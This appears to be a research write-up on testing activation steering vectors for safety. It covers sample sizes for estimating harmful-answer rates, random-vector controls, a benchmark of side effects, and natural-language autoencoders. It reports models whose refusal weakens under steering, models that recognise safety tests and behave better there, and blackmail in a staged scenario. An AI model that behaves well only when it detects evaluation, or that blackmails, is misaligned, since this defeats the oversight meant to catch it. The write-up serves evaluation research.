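| Harmful answers found | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
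| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

These figures hold only if the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80% of them, finding none on 100 prompts is compatible with a true harmful-answer rate of about 3.7%.

Screening a whole dictionary of features is much harder. Testing 1,000 features on 100 prompts at eight strengths takes

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times 8 = 800{,}000$$

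answers for one layer. That covers one sign and plain requests only. Adding the opposite sign and two attack templates brings the total to 4.8 million, and a clean result would still only limit each feature's failure rate to about 3% in each condition.

Some features will also pass screening by luck. If every one of the 1,000 features had a true failure rate of 3%, about 48 of them would still pass 100 prompts without a failure at any given strength. The developer would have to use new prompts to retest the features that passed before trusting them. The developer can stop testing a feature at its first harmful answer. If features vary as in the exponential model that fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues, stopping there would take an average of about 38 prompts per feature instead of 100.

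### Why a fixed prompt set is not a sample of future use

The calculations above assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the requests users will send. JailbreakBench doesn't meet this assumption, because it spreads its prompts evenly across ten categories and users' requests won't follow that distribution.

The mix of harmful requests can change the failure rate a lot. Under random steering, Llama complied with 13% of the fraud requests in JailbreakBench and 4.6% of all requests. If half of the harmful requests to a product for writing sales emails concerned fraud, and the other half resembled the rest of JailbreakBench, Llama would comply with about 8% of the product's harmful requests under the same vectors.

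Prompts within a set also resemble each other. A developer might build 3,000 prompts by putting each of 100 requests into 30 jailbreak templates, but 30 versions of one request carry less information than 30 different requests. A standard approximation for groups of size $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With $m = 30$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 440 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result is nearer 0.7% than 0.1%. Even that is optimistic, because prompts that share a template also tend to fail together. The weak transfer of failures between requests suggests that $\rho$ may be small for different requests under the same vector, but the correlation between versions of the same request could be much higher.

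Another problem with a public set is that developers tune on it. If someone picks the layer and strength that give the fewest failures on 100 prompts, the failure rate on those prompts will underestimate the rate on other prompts. Testing on a separate set, kept back until the configuration is final, avoids this. No fixed set, however, represents an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until something works.

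A developer could partly test a steered model by replaying a random sample of past requests through it. Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, using 9,000 coding queries drawn at random from its own staff's past use, and found no sabotage. If the queries were independent and the detection perfect, that result would limit the sabotage rate on such queries to about 0.03%. But harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 9,000 would contain about nine, far too few to test refusal. The developer would have to sample flagged requests separately and more heavily.

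### Random vectors as a control

A random-vector control compares the failure rate under the developer's vector with the rates under random vectors of the same length, applied in the same way. One random vector isn't enough, because random vectors differ a great deal in how much they weaken refusal. If the developer's vector is no different from a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest failure rate when compared with 19 random vectors. The highest rate is therefore fair evidence that its direction is more harmful than most.

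Each steering strength needs its own random-direction control, because larger random pushes do more damage. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which steers how much risk models take, is a good example. It collects a separate set of random-direction results at each strength and measures the steering effect in standard deviations of that set. It also groups results by vector when estimating error, so that many answers under one vector aren't counted as many independent vectors.

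The random-vector control helps explain why a steering direction fails, but a direction can match the control and still fail too often to release. For example, an SAE feature with a 4.6% failure rate would look no worse than the average random vector that Korznikov and colleagues tested, yet most developers should still not release it.

All of these tests are practical for a single vector. A developer might run 3,000 plain harmful requests, 3,000 with attacks and 1,000 borderline harmless ones, each with and without steering, which gives 14,000 answers. Testing 19 random vectors on 500 harmful requests each would add 9,500. The total of 23,500 is about 3% of the number needed for the basic screen of 1,000 features, though testing more steering strengths or signs would increase it.

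### Side effects beyond refusal

Most of the tests above count harmful answers. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025; first released as *SteeringControl*) is a benchmark that also measures how steering one behaviour changes others. Its 18 datasets cover nine areas: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

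The team compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two methods compute a difference of means and remove it from the activations, and one of these also adjusts the result to keep the component at its usual level. The other three add a direction: a contrastive vector, a principal component, or a set of components at successive layers. The team used each method to suppress refusal and to reduce each kind of hallucination and bias, and then measured all the behaviours it had not targeted.

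They summarise side effects as "entanglement", the root mean square change over the set $O$ of datasets outside the target area:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses, but it also makes an improvement count the same as a deterioration. The average can hide one bad result, too. If 15 datasets don't change and a sixteenth falls by 40 points, $E$ is only 10 points. A developer should therefore look at the separate scores.

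This measures the size of the side effects rather than how often they occurred. All five methods had substantial side effects. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal, every area changed substantially except a test of expert-level questions. Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76%, and performance on moral questions fell by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 28% to the left in some models and up to 25% to the right in others.

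Steering hardly changed reasoning scores, with average entanglement below 2% for every target. In Llama, average entanglement was over 10% for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement, which is another reason not to rely on exam questions alone.

Reducing hallucinations that contradict the text a model was given is an ordinary product goal, but steering Llama towards it left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, which otherwise tended to reduce side effects.

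In the standard set-up, the team discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless Alpaca prompts by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute and is a useful first check for any vector, but vectors that passed it still had side effects.

The benchmark tests refusal with plain harmful requests, so a developer who relies on it to protect refusal would miss failures that appear only under jailbreaks. Its entanglement measure compares a steered model with an unsteered one, so it can't separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model in general. Steering with random vectors on the same 18 datasets would separate the two.

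### Steering as part of a developer's safety tests

Developers also steer models to test them. A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the developer pushes its activations away from "this is an evaluation" and checks whether it behaves worse. An unintended effect on safety doesn't endanger users in this setting, but it can make the test result misleading.

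Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influenced some of its behaviour. In every attempt Anthropic made to inhibit that recognition, the model still did at least as well on alignment tests as earlier Claude models, and usually better. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that steering sometimes made Sonnet 4.5's answers more misaligned than they were without steering. These findings are compatible, and readers need both. Hua reports that similar steering had little effect on misalignment in Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic steered only the middle layer, and he thinks steering several layers might have suppressed awareness more fully.

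If a model behaves worse when steered to be less aware that it is being tested, its good behaviour may have depended on that awareness, or the vector may simply have weakened its safety behaviour, as vectors for JSON and sycophancy do. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute on GLM-5, an open-weight model, suggests that the second explanation is a real concern, though the details come from an AI-generated news summary (Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*) and deserve some caution. The team made control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a book on the top shelf and one about a book on the bottom shelf. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail in a staged scenario about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards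 the top shelf produced no blackmail and frequent remarks that the scenario was a test.

Labs should compare a steering direction with many unrelated vectors, although Smith concludes that they should rely less on such vectors as a baseline. A single unrelated vector is a poor baseline because it may have a large effect of its own, but without any controls the team might have attributed the whole change in blackmail to evaluation awareness. The controls should include both random directions and contrastive vectors from unrelated pairs, which resemble the tested vector more closely than random directions do.

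The model may also detect that someone is steering it. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that detection need not change the model's behaviour, but that an experimenter can't tell whether it did. Experimenters can check the method as a whole on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* does this with a model trained to do certain things only during evaluation, such as adding type hints to its Python code. Steering made the model act as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work, though a habit from special training may be easier to switch off than one that arises by itself.

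### Reading the activations in words

Behavioural tests can find only the failures that their prompts provoke. A tool that described a vector's effects inside the model might suggest what else to test. The closest to this so far is the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

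An NLA consists of two language models, both initialised from the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in this loss rewards true or readable explanations. To get readable text, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude and then penalised large departures from that starting point.

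The team has shown that NLAs are useful for auditing. NLAs detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, and on seven of those ten this awareness never appeared in the model's output. In a separate exercise, auditing agents with an NLA could find the cause of misbehaviour in a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data, but SAEs did not reliably help.

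NLA explanations can also show the effect of steering. They mentioned tests more often on all six evaluations when the team added a vector for evaluation awareness at a strength of 0.1, and less often when the team subtracted it. But the team knew what to look for. Noticing that a vector for JSON has weakened refusal is harder, and nobody has published a test of whether NLAs can do it.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a steering direction with a random vector. A system prompt implied that Opus 4.6 would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took an NLA explanation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back to activations and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than the random vector did, and every answer was still a number.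 They call this a toy setting, and they could not reproduce the underlying behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Using NLAs to screen steering vectors is so far only an idea. The team suggests, as future work, that more general models of this kind might predict how a proposed steering vector would change behaviour, without anyone running the experiment. One obstacle is that NLA explanations contain a substantial number of false claims about the text the model has read, although broad themes are more reliable than details. The NLAs in the study account for only 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so they could miss a small harmful component. They also take a lot of computing. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 data-centre processors, and each explanation runs to about 500 tokens.

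This idea would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take SAE features whose failure rates they have already measured, steer a model with each on harmless prompts, and have a judge rank the features by danger using only NLA explanations of later layers. If the ranking matched the measured failure rates much better than chance, developers could use it to decide which vectors to test first. They would still need behavioural tests to measure the risk.
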